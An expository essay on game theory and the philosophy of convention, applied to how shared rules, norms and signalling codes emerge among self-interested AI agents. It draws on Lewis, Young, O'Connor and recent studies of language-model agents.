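# Arbitrary conventions and substantive norms among self-interested AI agents

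## Games, payoffs and stable behaviour

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as buying supplies, setting a price or answering email on someone's behalf. When many agents interact repeatedly, each for its own benefit, they often develop shared rules that nobody designed. Some of these rules are conventions, which are shared patterns of behaviour that solve a coordination problem and have at least one workable alternative. For example, if a group of agents settles on one word for an object, another word would usually have worked as well. Other rules determine who gains and who loses. Agents may offer worse terms to partners with a certain label, or rival sellers may keep prices high at their customers' expense. A norm is a rule that agents expect one another to follow, usually with some penalty for breaking it, and a convention can become one.

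Harmless and harmful rules can arise from the same process, in which agents do more of whatever gets them better results. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes this process. A very small game is enough to show how it works.

### A game with two good outcomes

Two agents that work for different firms exchange orders. Each can use file format A or B. If the formats match, the order goes through and each agent earns 1. If they differ, the order fails and neither earns anything.

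| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent uses B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents are the players. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing, which may be fixed ("always A") or random ("A with probability 0.7"). The payoffs are the numbers in the cells, the agent's first and the partner's second, and they measure how well each outcome serves each player's goal. Game theorists call this a coordination game because each player does best by fitting the other's choice, and more than one pair of choices fits. We call this version the even game.

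A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The even game has three equilibria. In the first, both agents use A, and in the second, both use B. An agent that switches alone from either one lowers its own payoff by 1. In the third, each agent flips a coin to choose. Against an agent that flips a coin, A and B each earn 1/2 on average, so neither agent can gain by changing, though half of all orders fail.

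The idea of equilibrium leaves open which format the agents will use, and the philosopher David Lewis's account of convention addresses this question. His 1969 book *Convention* describes a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives his conditions in full. Applied to the file formats, they require that everyone uses A and expects everyone else to, and that the agents have roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of choices. Each agent must also want everyone to use A so long as all but one already do. Finally, there must be an alternative rule, here "use B", that each agent would want everyone to follow if all but one already did.

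Lewis added that all of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This condition is demanding for people, and more so for a program that adjusts a few probabilities. Several philosophers have attacked it. Tyler Burge objected to a related requirement, that people who follow a convention must know it has an alternative. He gave the example of an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language, though their language is still conventional. Robert Sugden's account suits simple learners better. He analysed conventions as behaviour that, once established, can resist invasion by deviants, whatever anyone knows about it.

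### What survives once it is common

Sugden's tool came from biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price brought the evolutionarily stable strategy into wide use in 1973, as a test of whether a population that shares one strategy can hold out against a rare newcomer. Write u(s, m) for the payoff of an agent that uses strategy s against a partner that uses m. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy m, one of two things holds:

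- u(s, s) > u(m, s); or
- u(s, s) = u(m, s) and u(s, m) > u(m, m).

While the newcomer is rare, almost every partner it meets uses s, so the payoff against s matters most. If the newcomer earns the same payoff against s as s itself does, the rare meetings with other newcomers determine whether it spreads.

In the even game, "always A" passes on the first line. Against an A-user, another A-user earns 1, a B-user earns 0, and an agent that uses A with probability q earns only q. "Always B" passes for the same reason. Coin-flipping, the only one of the three equilibria that treats A and B alike, fails. Everyone earns 1/2 against a coin-flipper, so the first line gives a tie and the second applies. Against an A-user, a coin-flipper earns 1/2 but another A-user earns 1, so a few A-users can spread among coin-flippers and break the equilibrium.

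The stability test leaves out how a population moves. The replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker set out in 1978, fill that in: strategies that earn more than the population's average become more common, at a rate proportional to the difference. Suppose a large population meets in random pairs and a share x of it uses A. Then

dx/dt = x × (payoff to A − average payoff).

An A-user meets another A-user with probability x, so it earns x on average. A B-user earns 1 − x. The population's average is x² + (1 − x)², and a little algebra gives

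dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

The sign depends only on the last bracket. At x = 0.6, A-users earn 0.6 against an average of 0.52, so A spreads until everyone uses it. At x = 0.4, they earn 0.4 against the same average, so A dies out. Any starting share above 50 per cent leads to A, and any share below it leads to B. These two ranges are the basins of attraction of the two outcomes. The formats themselves do not explain why populations starting at 51 and 49 per cent end up with opposite rules.

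Under this equation, if nobody uses A, then x is 0 and stays at 0, however well A would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives the example of a population of pure cooperators, which keeps cooperating forever under the replicator dynamics because no defector can appear.

### When one option pays more

If a match on A gives each agent a payoff of 2, while a match on B still gives 1, A-users receive 2x and B-users receive 1 − x. The dividing point therefore falls to one third, and A has the larger basin. B remains evolutionarily stable, though, because a lone A-user among B-users still receives nothing, so a population that began with B can stay with it even though A is the better format.

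Random switching weakens that hold. *Replicator dynamics with mutations for games with a continuous strategy space* adds a term to the equation for agents that change strategy at random at rate σ. With the payoffs above, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 1) + σ(1 − 2x). When σ is small, the population can still settle near all A or all B, with a few agents playing the other strategy. Once σ passes about 0.11, the resting point near B disappears, and the population ends up mostly at A from any starting point.

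The better outcome does not always have the larger basin. For example, in the safe-B game, format B is plain enough for any agent to read, so a B-user earns 3 whatever its partner does. Format A is richer, and an A-user earns 4 if its partner also uses A but only 1 if it does not.

| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent uses A | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Agent uses B | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

Both using A is payoff-dominant because it gives each agent more than both using B does. Both using B is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two options means that B is the better choice for an agent that thinks its partner equally likely to do either. Here A would bring 2.5 on average and B would bring 3. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced both ideas, tested for risk dominance by multiplying the two players' losses from deviating alone at each equilibrium and comparing the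 products. An agent that abandons A while its partner stays loses 1, and one that abandons B loses 2, so the products are 1 for A and 4 for B. A now gives the higher average payoff only when more than two thirds of the population use it, so two thirds of the possible starting points lead to B.

This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who must choose between a stag that takes everyone to catch and a hare that each can catch alone. Seumas Miller pointed out that a hare hunter does not care what the others hunt, so hunting hare fails Lewis's condition that each wants the others to conform. That leaves hunting stag with no alternative convention, so by Lewis's definition it is not a convention either. For learning agents, it seems more useful to require only that a workable alternative exists, and using A meets that looser requirement.

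The threshold can be much higher than two thirds. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) uses a game in which two agents each choose "query" or "local". Each agent receives 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both choose "local", yet querying is the better choice only if an agent believes its partner is more than 90 per cent likely to query.

### How mistakes choose between outcomes

So far, the starting point has determined which equilibrium a group reaches. But real agents make mistakes, and over a long enough run these can matter more than the starting point. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) showed that a group can learn to play a coordination game without common knowledge and with only a little rationality, and that when mistakes are rare, the group typically spends almost all of its time in one equilibrium.

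Bokrantz (2010), in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*, describes players who each look at a random sample of recent plays and choose the best reply to it. If nobody makes mistakes, play settles permanently on one equilibrium, which depends on the history of play. Occasional mistakes mean that no outcome is permanent, and how stable each one is depends on how many mistakes it takes to move the population out of it.

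Suppose agents in the safe-B game respond to samples of ten plays. If everyone uses A, four mistaken Bs in one sample make B the best reply, because A's share has dropped below two thirds. If everyone uses B, it takes seven mistaken As to make A the best reply. If each mistake has a probability of one in a hundred, seven mistakes in a sample are roughly a million times less likely than four. The population occasionally leaves B, but it leaves A far more often, so it spends nearly all its time at B. Young proved that in games with two players, two options and two strict equilibria, only an outcome that is at least weakly risk-dominant survives in this way as mistakes become vanishingly rare. In the same year, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) found in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* that continuing mutations drastically reduce the number of equilibria that last.

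Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates how often a pair of agents plays each outcome under exactly these payoffs, when one agent at a time revises its choice and usually picks the better option. When choices are very noisy, the pair spends 26 per cent of its time with both at A and 43 per cent with both at B. With less noise the figures are 11.5 and 85 per cent, and with very little, B's share is 99.995 per cent. The agents settle on B, the outcome that best withstands a partner's errors, even though it is worth 3 to each of them and both choosing A is worth 4. Garrido-Merchán argues that more data or a larger network would not help, because this is not a failure to optimise.

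In the even game, leaving A takes as many mistakes as leaving B, so mistakes favour neither rule and in the long run the population spends half its time with each. The choice between them is therefore arbitrary in a strong sense, though arbitrariness comes in degrees.

Young's result depends on how the mistakes happen. Bokrantz describes a variant by Hurkens in which players can sample the same past play more than once. A single error can then count several times, and both outcomes of the stag hunt survive. *Coalitional stochastic stability* cites Ellison's warning that errors can take a very long time to flip a population, and Bergin and Lipman's proof that suitably chosen error rates can select any stable outcome. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026), sufficiently risk-seeking learners in large populations end up at the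 equilibrium with the higher payoff, and sufficiently risk-averse ones at the safer one. For someone running a few hundred agents for a few weeks, the basins of attraction are probably the better guide to what will happen, and the long-run result shows which way errors push.

### Three ways an AI agent can be driven by payoff

Payoffs can shape an agent's behaviour through training, the text in its prompt, or the people who decide which agents to run. The replicator equation describes some of these processes better than others.

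In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Börgers and Sarin proved a link between this kind of learning and the replicator dynamics in 1997. Suppose an agent uses A with probability x. After using A and earning u, a number between 0 and 1, it raises x by αu(1 − x), where α is a small step size. After using B and earning u, it lowers x by αux. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the expected change is αx(1 − x) times the difference between what A and B earn. This is the replicator equation, with x as one agent's probability instead of a population's share. When two such learners play the even game, the line between the two basins of attraction is where their probabilities of using A add up to 1. A pair that starts at 0.7 and 0.4 heads for A, as long as the steps are small enough for luck to average out.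 Garrido-Merchán describes a basin of attraction as "which equilibrium the seed selects", where the seed is the random numbers that set up a training run.

The theorem holds for very small steps over a fixed stretch of time, and it applies to an agent whose whole policy is a short list of probabilities. It does not cover large neural networks. This kind of learner also has the same blind spot. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that it stops changing once its probability reaches 0 or 1. Many training methods avoid this by forcing some exploration. A standard example is Q-learning with a constant level of randomness in its choices, whose limiting equation is the replicator equation plus a term that pushes behaviour toward an even mix, much like the random switching above.

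A language model can also adjust without training, by reading a record of earlier rounds in its prompt. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) includes a typical prompt of this kind, with the payoffs for each pair of actions, the history so far, and a request for the next move. This looks more like Young's players, who sample recent play, than like the replicator dynamics. A model that reads the payoff table could switch to an option that nobody has used yet, which the replicator equation rules out.

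Researchers disagree about whether models use the payoffs in this way. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, gave models their earlier answers with a numerical score for each, saw the answers improve as the list grew, and concluded that the models were optimising the score. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, found that flipping, randomising or deleting the scores left the improvement almost unchanged on coding problems and a simulated science course. When they held the stored attempts fixed, true scores beat both random and flipped ones in only 14 of 360 pairings of model and problem. Showing a model earlier attempts without scores raised the share of its outputs that matched one of them from 16 to 34 per cent.

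These were single-player tasks run on small and mid-sized models, so the results do not establish how a stronger model behaves with a partner. But they show that improvement alone is poor evidence of learning from reward. This matters for interpreting experiments on conventions, because in the even game the best reply to a history is whichever option is more frequent in it. An agent that maximises its payoff will therefore make the same choices as an agent that repeats what it has mostly seen, and both will produce a convention. In the safe-B game, their choices can differ. If 60 per cent of past plays were A, A yields 2.8 on average and B yields 3, so the maximiser picks B and the copier picks A.

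Other evidence suggests that the theory fits prompted models only loosely. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number does not change the outcome of the replicator dynamics, but *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that five language models, taken together, became more cooperative as the payoffs grew into ordinary whole numbers. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of stag hunts among language-model agents, uses evolutionary theories as reference points and warns that they do not establish that the models follow such dynamics.

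Payoffs can also act through deployers, the people and firms who choose which agents to run. The replicator dynamics fit this case closely, even if no individual agent learns anything. Suppose each deployer occasionally compares its earnings with those of another deployer chosen at random and, if the other earned more, copies that deployer's agent with a probability proportional to the difference. Schlag showed in 1998 that this rule yields the replicator dynamics.

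In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users. Each user had a language model and an instruction to be either selfish or collective-minded, and the model wrote a fixed strategy to match. Users compared earnings in random pairs. A user copied an equally successful peer half the time and one with the largest possible lead about 73 per cent of the time, so choices that earned more tended to spread. This process favours doing better than one's peers, which can still leave everyone with low earnings. Occasional random changes kept both instructions and all models available. In a game of contributions to a common fund, groups of 64 ended with 11 per cent of users on the collective instruction and with total earnings only 4 per cent of the way from the worst possible result to the best. In groups of four, the figures were 40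 and 65 per cent.

In that simulation, users copied a model and an instruction without seeing the strategy that came with the model. A harmful habit can therefore spread among deployers as part of a profitable package. The copies may also be inexact. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents that went bankrupt were removed from a population of 20, and a language model wrote each replacement's instructions by altering those of an existing agent. New strategies can enter such a population at any time, and one of them may displace a rule that has held against every earlier rival.

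## Two questions to ask of a shared rule

Whether a shared rule could have been different is a separate question from who gains and who loses by it. In the even game, the group could just as well have settled on the other file format, and no agent is worse off because of the group's choice.

One of Lewis's own examples shows how the answers can come apart. In his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, local telephone calls used to end without warning after three minutes. Residents came to expect that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. Van Tiel and Geurts (2022), in *Conventions, coordination, and arbitrariness*, give the situation these payoffs, with the original caller's first:

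| | Other person rings | Other person waits |
|---|---|---|
| Original caller rings | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Original caller waits | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both people want to keep talking, but whoever makes the call pays for it. The opposite rule would have worked just as well, so the choice is as arbitrary as one between file formats. Yet under either rule, the caller gets a payoff of 1 and the other person gets 2.

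Putting the two questions together gives four combinations:

| | Nobody loses by the rule | The rule determines who gains and who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Could easily have been otherwise | Agents use format A when format B is just as good | The original caller rings back and pays |
| Could hardly have been otherwise | Agents use a short name for something they mention constantly | Agents send uncompressed files over a network that someone else pays for |

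A 26-syllable name would also pick out a cat, as Verbeek (2008) remarks in *Conventions and Moral Norms*, but it would be a worse convention for everyone who used it. In the network example, each agent avoids the work of compressing its files whatever the others do, so self-interested agents end up not compressing from almost any starting point. The harm falls on the network's owner, an outsider who had no part in the choice.

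Whether a person gains or loses from a rule depends on what the rule is compared with. If the rule has workable alternatives, the natural comparison is with what each person would receive under those. If it has none, the comparison can be with what each person would receive if the agents did not behave this way at all.

### Degrees of arbitrariness

*Measuring Conventionality* (O'Connor 2020) argues that Lewis's distinction between rules that have a workable alternative and rules that don't is too crude. It starts from Margaret Gilbert's objection that all of Lewis's conditions can hold even when one equilibrium is far more attractive than the other. Suppose two agents earn 1 each if both use format A and 100 each if both use B. Both matches are equilibria, so "everyone uses B" should count as a convention under Lewis's conditions. But anyone explaining why the agents use B would point to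 the higher payoff and hardly mention chance.

Lewis thought that if the alternative is poor enough, members of the group could never have common knowledge that others would follow it, so it is not a real alternative and the better option is not a convention. O'Connor instead lets B's payoff rise gradually from 1 to 100 and says the choice becomes less and less arbitrary. This avoids having to name a payoff at which the choice stops being a convention.

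Ruth Millikan instead defines conventions by how they spread. In *Language Conventions Made Simple*, they are patterns that people reproduce partly because of precedent, and not because the pattern does its job better than others would. *Convention for One* illustrates this with a parent who slices bread with a knife and says "gesundheit" when someone sneezes. Children copy the use of the knife because a fork would work badly, so that habit is not a convention. They copy "gesundheit" only because of the precedent, so it is a convention.

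O'Connor notes that Millikan also described a convention as something unlikely to emerge a second time. The word "fork" fits this description because another culture would almost certainly use a different sound, but driving on the right does not, since a country that started again would have about an even chance of choosing the right. O'Connor concludes that the number of options matters as well as their payoffs.

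*Natural Conventions and Indirect Speech Acts* (Simons and Zollman, 2019) describes three scales for this variation within Lewis's definition. A convention is more natural, and so less arbitrary, if it produces better outcomes, is harder to disturb, or is more likely to emerge. *Inherent and probabilistic naturalness* (Gasparri, 2023) calls these scales quality, stability and availability.

O'Connor applies them to a game in which a match on A is worth 1 and a match on B is worth 50. B has the higher quality and is also more stable. If about 2 per cent of a group switches from A to B, the rest will follow, whereas about 98 per cent would have to abandon B to move the group back to A. B is also more available, because 98 per cent of starting points lead to it.

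The scales can rank the same rules differently. In the safe-B game, A has the higher quality, but B has the larger basin of attraction, which makes it more stable and more available. Availability can also vary on its own. Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go in New York to meet someone they could not contact, and a surprising number chose Grand Central Station at noon. Other places and times would have worked equally well, but Grand Central at noon came to mind more readily.

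Gasparri objects that the scales measure different kinds of thing. Quality and stability are properties of a pattern of behaviour, whereas availability is the probability that the pattern becomes a convention. Suppose a group is almost certain to try an obvious but poor option first, then give it up and settle on a better one. The better option is more likely to become the convention, even though the poor one is more likely to appear first. How agents behave in the first few rounds may therefore be a bad guide to the rule they end up with.

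A bias can make one outcome likely without removing the alternative. Van Tiel and Geurts discuss a study of 25 languages in which speakers of all but three tended to match the nonsense word "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. They point out that even if everyone called ping-pong balls "bouba", each person would switch to "kiki" if everyone else did. "Bouba" would therefore still be arbitrary in Lewis's sense, though "kiki" may never have been as likely to catch on.

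### O'Connor's measure

O'Connor measures arbitrariness by how much one learns, on average, from finding out which rule emerged. If the outcome was certain, one learns nothing, and if many outcomes were equally likely, one learns a lot. Information theory has a standard formula for this, the Shannon entropy. Learning that an outcome with probability p occurred provides −log₂ p bits of information, so rarer outcomes provide more. The entropy is the average over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

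H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If nothing is known about where the population starts, O'Connor takes the size of each basin of attraction as the probability of that outcome. In the even game the two basins are equal, so each outcome has probability 0.5 and provides 1 bit. The entropy is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. When a match on B has 50 times the payoff, B has probability 0.98 and the other outcome has probability 0.02. They provide about 0.03 and 5.64 bits respectively, so the entropy, which is their weighted average, is 0.14 bits. If a group could settle on any of ten names with equal probability, each name provides log₂ 10 bits, so the entropy is about 3.3 bits.

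The entropy is zero only if a single outcome was certain, and it has no upper limit. O'Connor concludes that almost every shared rule is at least slightly conventional. The entropy describes the whole problem, though, and a particular outcome can be far more surprising than the average. In the 50-to-1 game, the entropy is 0.14 bits, but the surprise of ending up with A is 5.64 bits.

Entropy bears only on the first question, because it doesn't measure what the outcomes are worth. When a match on A is worth 2 and a match on B is worth 1, two thirds of the starting points lead to the better format. In the safe-B game, two thirds lead to the format with the lower payoff, yet both games have an entropy of 0.92 bits. The telephone game and the even game both have an entropy of 1 bit, although the telephone game's rule makes one person pay.

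The probabilities can also come from counting real cases. O'Connor uses Murdock and Provost's 1973 survey of which sex performs various tasks in 185 cultures. Making leather goods scores 0.99 bits, because it falls to men about as often as to women. Spinning, which is mostly women's work, scores 0.52, and hunting large aquatic animals, which only men do, scores 0. In a sample of 402 languages, the basic order of subject, verb and object scores 1.57 bits. It would score 2.59 if all six orders were equally common. Researchers can count outcomes for AI agents in the same way if they can run the same group many times.

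### Why the number depends on the model

O'Connor admits that the result depends on how one represents the situation, including which options one counts and how finely one divides the outcomes. If two friends choose between their two favourite films each week, a model with two options gives 1 bit. Adding the unlikely option that they skip the film and talk raises the figure slightly. If someone counts upper-case and lower-case versions of the ten names as different names, and all are equally likely, the entropy rises from 3.3 to 4.3 bits, though nothing about the agents has changed.

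Using basin sizes as probabilities also assumes that every starting mix is equally likely. If a country without a driving rule has many immigrants from places where people drive on the right, it will probably start with most people driving on the right, so its choice is less arbitrary than you would conclude from the basin sizes.

The rule of change can matter even more. For models in which agents keep making mistakes, O'Connor suggests calculating entropy from the share of time the population spends at each outcome. When mistakes were very rare, Garrido-Merchán's pair of agents spent 99.995 per cent of its time at B in the safe-B game, which gives an entropy below 0.001 bits, compared with 0.92 from the basins. In the even game, both methods give about 1 bit when mistakes are rare, so the claim that its outcome is arbitrary is much more secure.

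The modeller must also decide which surrounding facts to hold fixed. If women in some society already hunt small game, they are more likely to process the skins as well, so the division of skin processing looks less arbitrary once the division of hunting is taken as given. Even with real data, someone has to decide what counts as the same outcome. Many languages also share a word order because they are related, so they are poor independent trials.

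O'Connor advises choosing the representation that suits the question. That seems right, but it means an entropy figure has little meaning without a description of the model behind it. Two figures are comparable only if their models represent the options, starting points and rule of change in the same way.

### Three kinds of norm

Ullmann-Margalit, in *The Emergence of Norms* (1977), classified norms by the problem they solve: prisoner's dilemmas, coordination problems or situations of inequality. This classification is a useful start on the question of who gains and who loses.

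Hume's two farmers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each needs help to bring in the harvest, and each would prefer to receive help without giving any. Verbeek gives them these payoffs:

| | Partner helps | Partner refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer helps | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Farmer refuses | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each farmer does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so both refuse and receive 1 instead of 2. A norm of mutual aid, with sanctions for breaking it, can make helping worthwhile. Sunstein (2016), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, lists paying taxes, voting and keeping promises as similar cases. Both farmers are better off if the norm holds than if neither follows it.

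In coordination problems, the players' interests largely coincide, though not always perfectly. Two friends may both want to meet in New York even though Penn Station would suit one of them better than Grand Central. A norm helps the players settle on the same solution. Ullmann-Margalit held that social pressure slightly raises the value of the established solution, but Sunstein thinks strong pressure can change payoffs a great deal.

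Ullmann-Margalit's third kind of norm, the norm of partiality, protects an arrangement that favours one party. Suppose an employer receives 6 and a worker receives 2, and neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the worker walks out, both receive 1. The worker loses 1 but closes a gap of 4, and a worker who cares enough about the gap may do it. The employer could respond with force or share some of the benefits, but Ullmann-Margalit thought a norm more effective. Piper's (1988) *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit's The Emergence of Norms* explains that under such a norm people come to see walking out as wrong as well as disadvantageous. The norm looks impersonal, which hides what Ullmann-Margalit called "an exercise of power".

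Her examples were private property and inheritance, and Sunstein finds them doubtful. Law protects both, and property can also be seen as the solution to a prisoner's dilemma. He suspects norms of partiality are harder to maintain than the other kinds, unless the disadvantaged believe they benefit. But people can come to prefer the position they are in, or hide their discontent because they fear sanctions.

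Learning agents may not need a norm of partiality to keep an unequal arrangement in place. An agent that learns only from its own reward has no reason to accept a payoff of 1 instead of 2 to narrow the gap with another agent. It therefore does not pose the threat that the norm exists to contain, and the unequal equilibrium can last without the norm. This changes if an agent's reward, or its deployer's decision to keep using it, depends on how it compares with others.

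Piper's main criticism concerns the word "emergence". If two players care only about their own payoffs, she argues, nothing inside a prisoner's dilemma will produce a norm of honour. Giving them such a norm changes their motives, which removes the dilemma without solving it. In coordination problems, she thinks, people coordinate because something makes one option stand out. If a call is cut off, someone who knows that the other person has arthritic hands will ring back, and the habit becomes a norm only afterwards. Ullmann-Margalit had set aside the question of how norms actually arise, so the classification covers only what a norm does for the parties.

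### How far conventions reach into morality

Verbeek offers one possible origin by asking whether helping could become a convention between the two farmers. Lewis required the parties to a convention to have roughly the same preferences, but moral norms matter most when preferences conflict, so Verbeek drops that requirement.

If they meet only once, it could not. Suppose instead that after each harvest they meet again with probability p, and that each remembers what the other did. A farmer playing tit-for-tat helps the first time and then copies the partner's last move. Against such a partner, always helping earns 2 + 2p + 2p² + …, which equals 2/(1 − p). Always refusing earns 3 + p + p² + …, which equals 2 + 1/(1 − p). With these payoffs, helping is better when p is above one half, not one third as Verbeek states.

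Tit-for-tat still falls short of Lewis's conditions, because a farmer who always helps does just as well among tit-for-tat players. One accidental refusal also sets off a series of alternating refusals. Verbeek therefore turns to a strategy he calls T1, following a suggestion of Sugden's. Under T1, a farmer who wrongly refuses loses good standing and regains it by helping once, whatever the partner does. If the farmers occasionally make mistakes, T1 is the only best reply to itself. T2 and T3, which require two or three rounds of help to regain good standing, can also be stable, and so can never helping.

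The two questions have different answers for different parts of this norm. Whether an offender owes one round of help or two is fairly arbitrary, and over time the choice affects both farmers equally if they are equally prone to mistakes. But each farmer gets about 2 per harvest if they help each other and about 1 if they don't.

Critics object that moral norms are not contingent in this way, because nobody can imagine a workable alternative to the rule against murder. Verbeek replies that self-interest already rules out many outcomes, such as one farmer always cheating while the other always helps. The rule against murder is also partly conventional, since societies have differed over who counts as innocent, whether voluntary euthanasia is an exception, and whether the rule binds rulers.

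A defender of Lewis could add that an outcome without killing stands out because it is morally better. Verbeek argues that if the moral reason already favours that outcome, there was no coordination problem and no need for a convention, and if it does not, the choice is again contingent. One way out is relativism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Gilbert Harman's view that moral statements are true only relative to a society's conventions. But a conventional origin does not imply relativism. If a society's conventions make someone the owner of a house, for example, it is simply true that they own it.

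Verbeek responds by separating the reasons for following a rule from the reasons for having it. Once everyone expects everyone else to follow a rule, each agent has sufficient reason to comply. Lewis's theory cannot establish whether the rule itself is justified. A self-interested agent has the same kind of reason to follow a harmful equilibrium as a harmless one, so agents' compliance is no evidence that their rule is acceptable.

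Psychologists have tried to use people's judgements to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Elliot Turiel asked children whether an act would still be wrong if a teacher or a rule allowed it. They tended to say that hitting another child would still be wrong, but wearing the wrong clothes to school would not. On this view, moral rules concern matters such as harm and hold whatever an authority permits, while conventional rules depend on local authority and custom.

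Philosophers still disagree about what distinguishes moral from conventional judgements, and some doubt that moral judgements form a distinct kind at all. Southwood, in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, describes two standard accounts. The Form View draws the distinction by formal properties of the principles behind a judgement, such as whether they apply to everyone, and the Content View by what those principles are about. Southwood argues that even the most promising versions of both face serious difficulties, and proposes a Grounds View, which looks at a person's reasons for the judgement. According to a review in Jotwell, the grounds of a conventional judgement must refer to a social practice, while the grounds of a moral judgement do so only where a practice merely creates the conditions under which a moral principle applies.

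Driving illustrates that exception. Driving on the right in Britain is wrong because it endangers people. Custom makes the right-hand side dangerous there, but endangering people is wrong whatever the custom. So breaking an entirely arbitrary rule can be morally wrong.

The Grounds View applies to beings that make judgements and have reasons for them, and it is unclear whether a reward-driven program does either. Without settling that question, one can still ask how likely the alternatives were and what each person receives.

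### Hard cases

Some rules always harm someone, but which group they harm is arbitrary. Suppose each agent has a red or a blue label, and in each run, agents with one label get the larger share of every deal. The favored label is red in half of all runs and blue in the other half. The entropy of which label loses is 1 bit, the same as for the file formats. But one label loses in every run, so the entropy of whether either label loses is 0. A designer who looked only at the first number might mistake the rule for a harmless convention.

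The same approach works when some runs end fairly. Say that red is favoured in 40 per cent of runs, blue in 40 per cent and neither in 20 per cent. The total entropy is 1.52 bits, which divides into two parts:

- Whether anyone loses has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and contributes 0.72 bits.
- Which label loses is worth 1 bit, but it arises in only 80 per cent of runs, so it contributes 0.8 bits.

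The measure depends on how one sorts the outcomes, so one can sort them by each feature separately and see how easily that feature could have been different.

In the telephone case, the size of the loss depends on who fills each role. If two people start calls equally often, each averages 1.5 and the rule affects them equally. But if one of them always has to make the first call, that person bears the loss every time.

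A rule can also be good for everyone who follows it and bad for others. *Competition as a socially desirable dilemma* describes a cartel as a group of firms in which each would do best by breaking the agreement while the rest kept it. A norm of loyalty solves the firms' prisoner's dilemma, as mutual aid does for the farmers, but their customers pay for it. Sunstein credits Ullmann-Margalit with the observation that law sometimes ought to keep people in such a dilemma, as antitrust law does with competing firms. A payoff table that lists only the sellers leaves out the harm to customers, so the second question has to cover people outside the game. A rule with losers is not necessarily bad, however, since price competition costs the sellers money too.

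A good functional explanation also doesn't settle who benefits. O'Connor models a household in which two partners must divide two kinds of work, and one division yields more than the other. The entropy of the outcome is 1 bit when the advantage is zero, 0.47 when it is 4 for each partner, and 0.24 when it is 9. But the advantage can differ between partners, so a division of work can be highly predictable and increase the household's total while giving most of the increase to one of them.

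Even a choice of file format can become an ethical matter. Suppose a group has settled on format A, and a newcomer arrives whose systems can read only B. The newcomer must pay to convert or go without the group's business, a burden the founding members never faced. The choice of A is still arbitrary, but it now puts the newcomer at a disadvantage.

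## How signals acquire meaning when interests coincide

A signal means nothing until a sender and a receiver use it in matching ways, whereas the file formats in the even game worked before anyone chose between them. W. V. Quine and other philosophers doubted that conventions could explain meaning, since people would already need a language to agree on them. Lewis replied in *Convention* with a small game in which two players can arrive at a code without any agreement.

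### Two states, two signals, two acts

Suppose one agent, the sender, monitors a website and can see whether a fault is in the database or the network. A second agent, the receiver, can restart either one but cannot see where the fault is. The sender sends signal A or signal B, and the receiver then chooses which one to restart. Each agent gets a payoff of 1 if the restart fixes the fault and 0 if it doesn't. The two faults are equally common, and nothing is deducted from the payoffs for sending a signal.

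A sender's strategy assigns a signal to each fault, and a receiver's strategy assigns a restart to each signal, so each player has four strategies. The table shows the average payoff, which is the same for both players.

| | A: database, B: network | A: network, B: database | Always database | Always network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: A, network: B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Database: B, network: A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
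| Always A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the two pairs that earn 1, which Lewis called signalling systems, the receiver always acts correctly. Both are strict equilibria, because either player would earn less if it alone changed its strategy.

Four other pairs in the table are also equilibria, called pooling equilibria, in which the sender always sends the same signal and the receiver always restarts the same thing. Neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone, because the receiver ignores the signal and the sender never varies it.

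Lewis thought players could settle on one signalling system because it stood out. His example was a traveller who warns others about quicksand by sinking a scarecrow into it up to the chest. Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, objects that the warning works only if people already take a scarecrow to represent a person, which is the kind of fact the theory was supposed to explain. Lewis's explanation also doesn't apply to the website game, where neither code stands out.

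Evolutionary models don't rely on salience. If each agent is the sender half of the time and the receiver the other half, a strategy combines one of the four sending rules with one of the four receiving rules, which gives 16 strategies. Wärneryd proved in 1993 that the evolutionarily stable strategies in games like this are exactly the signalling systems.

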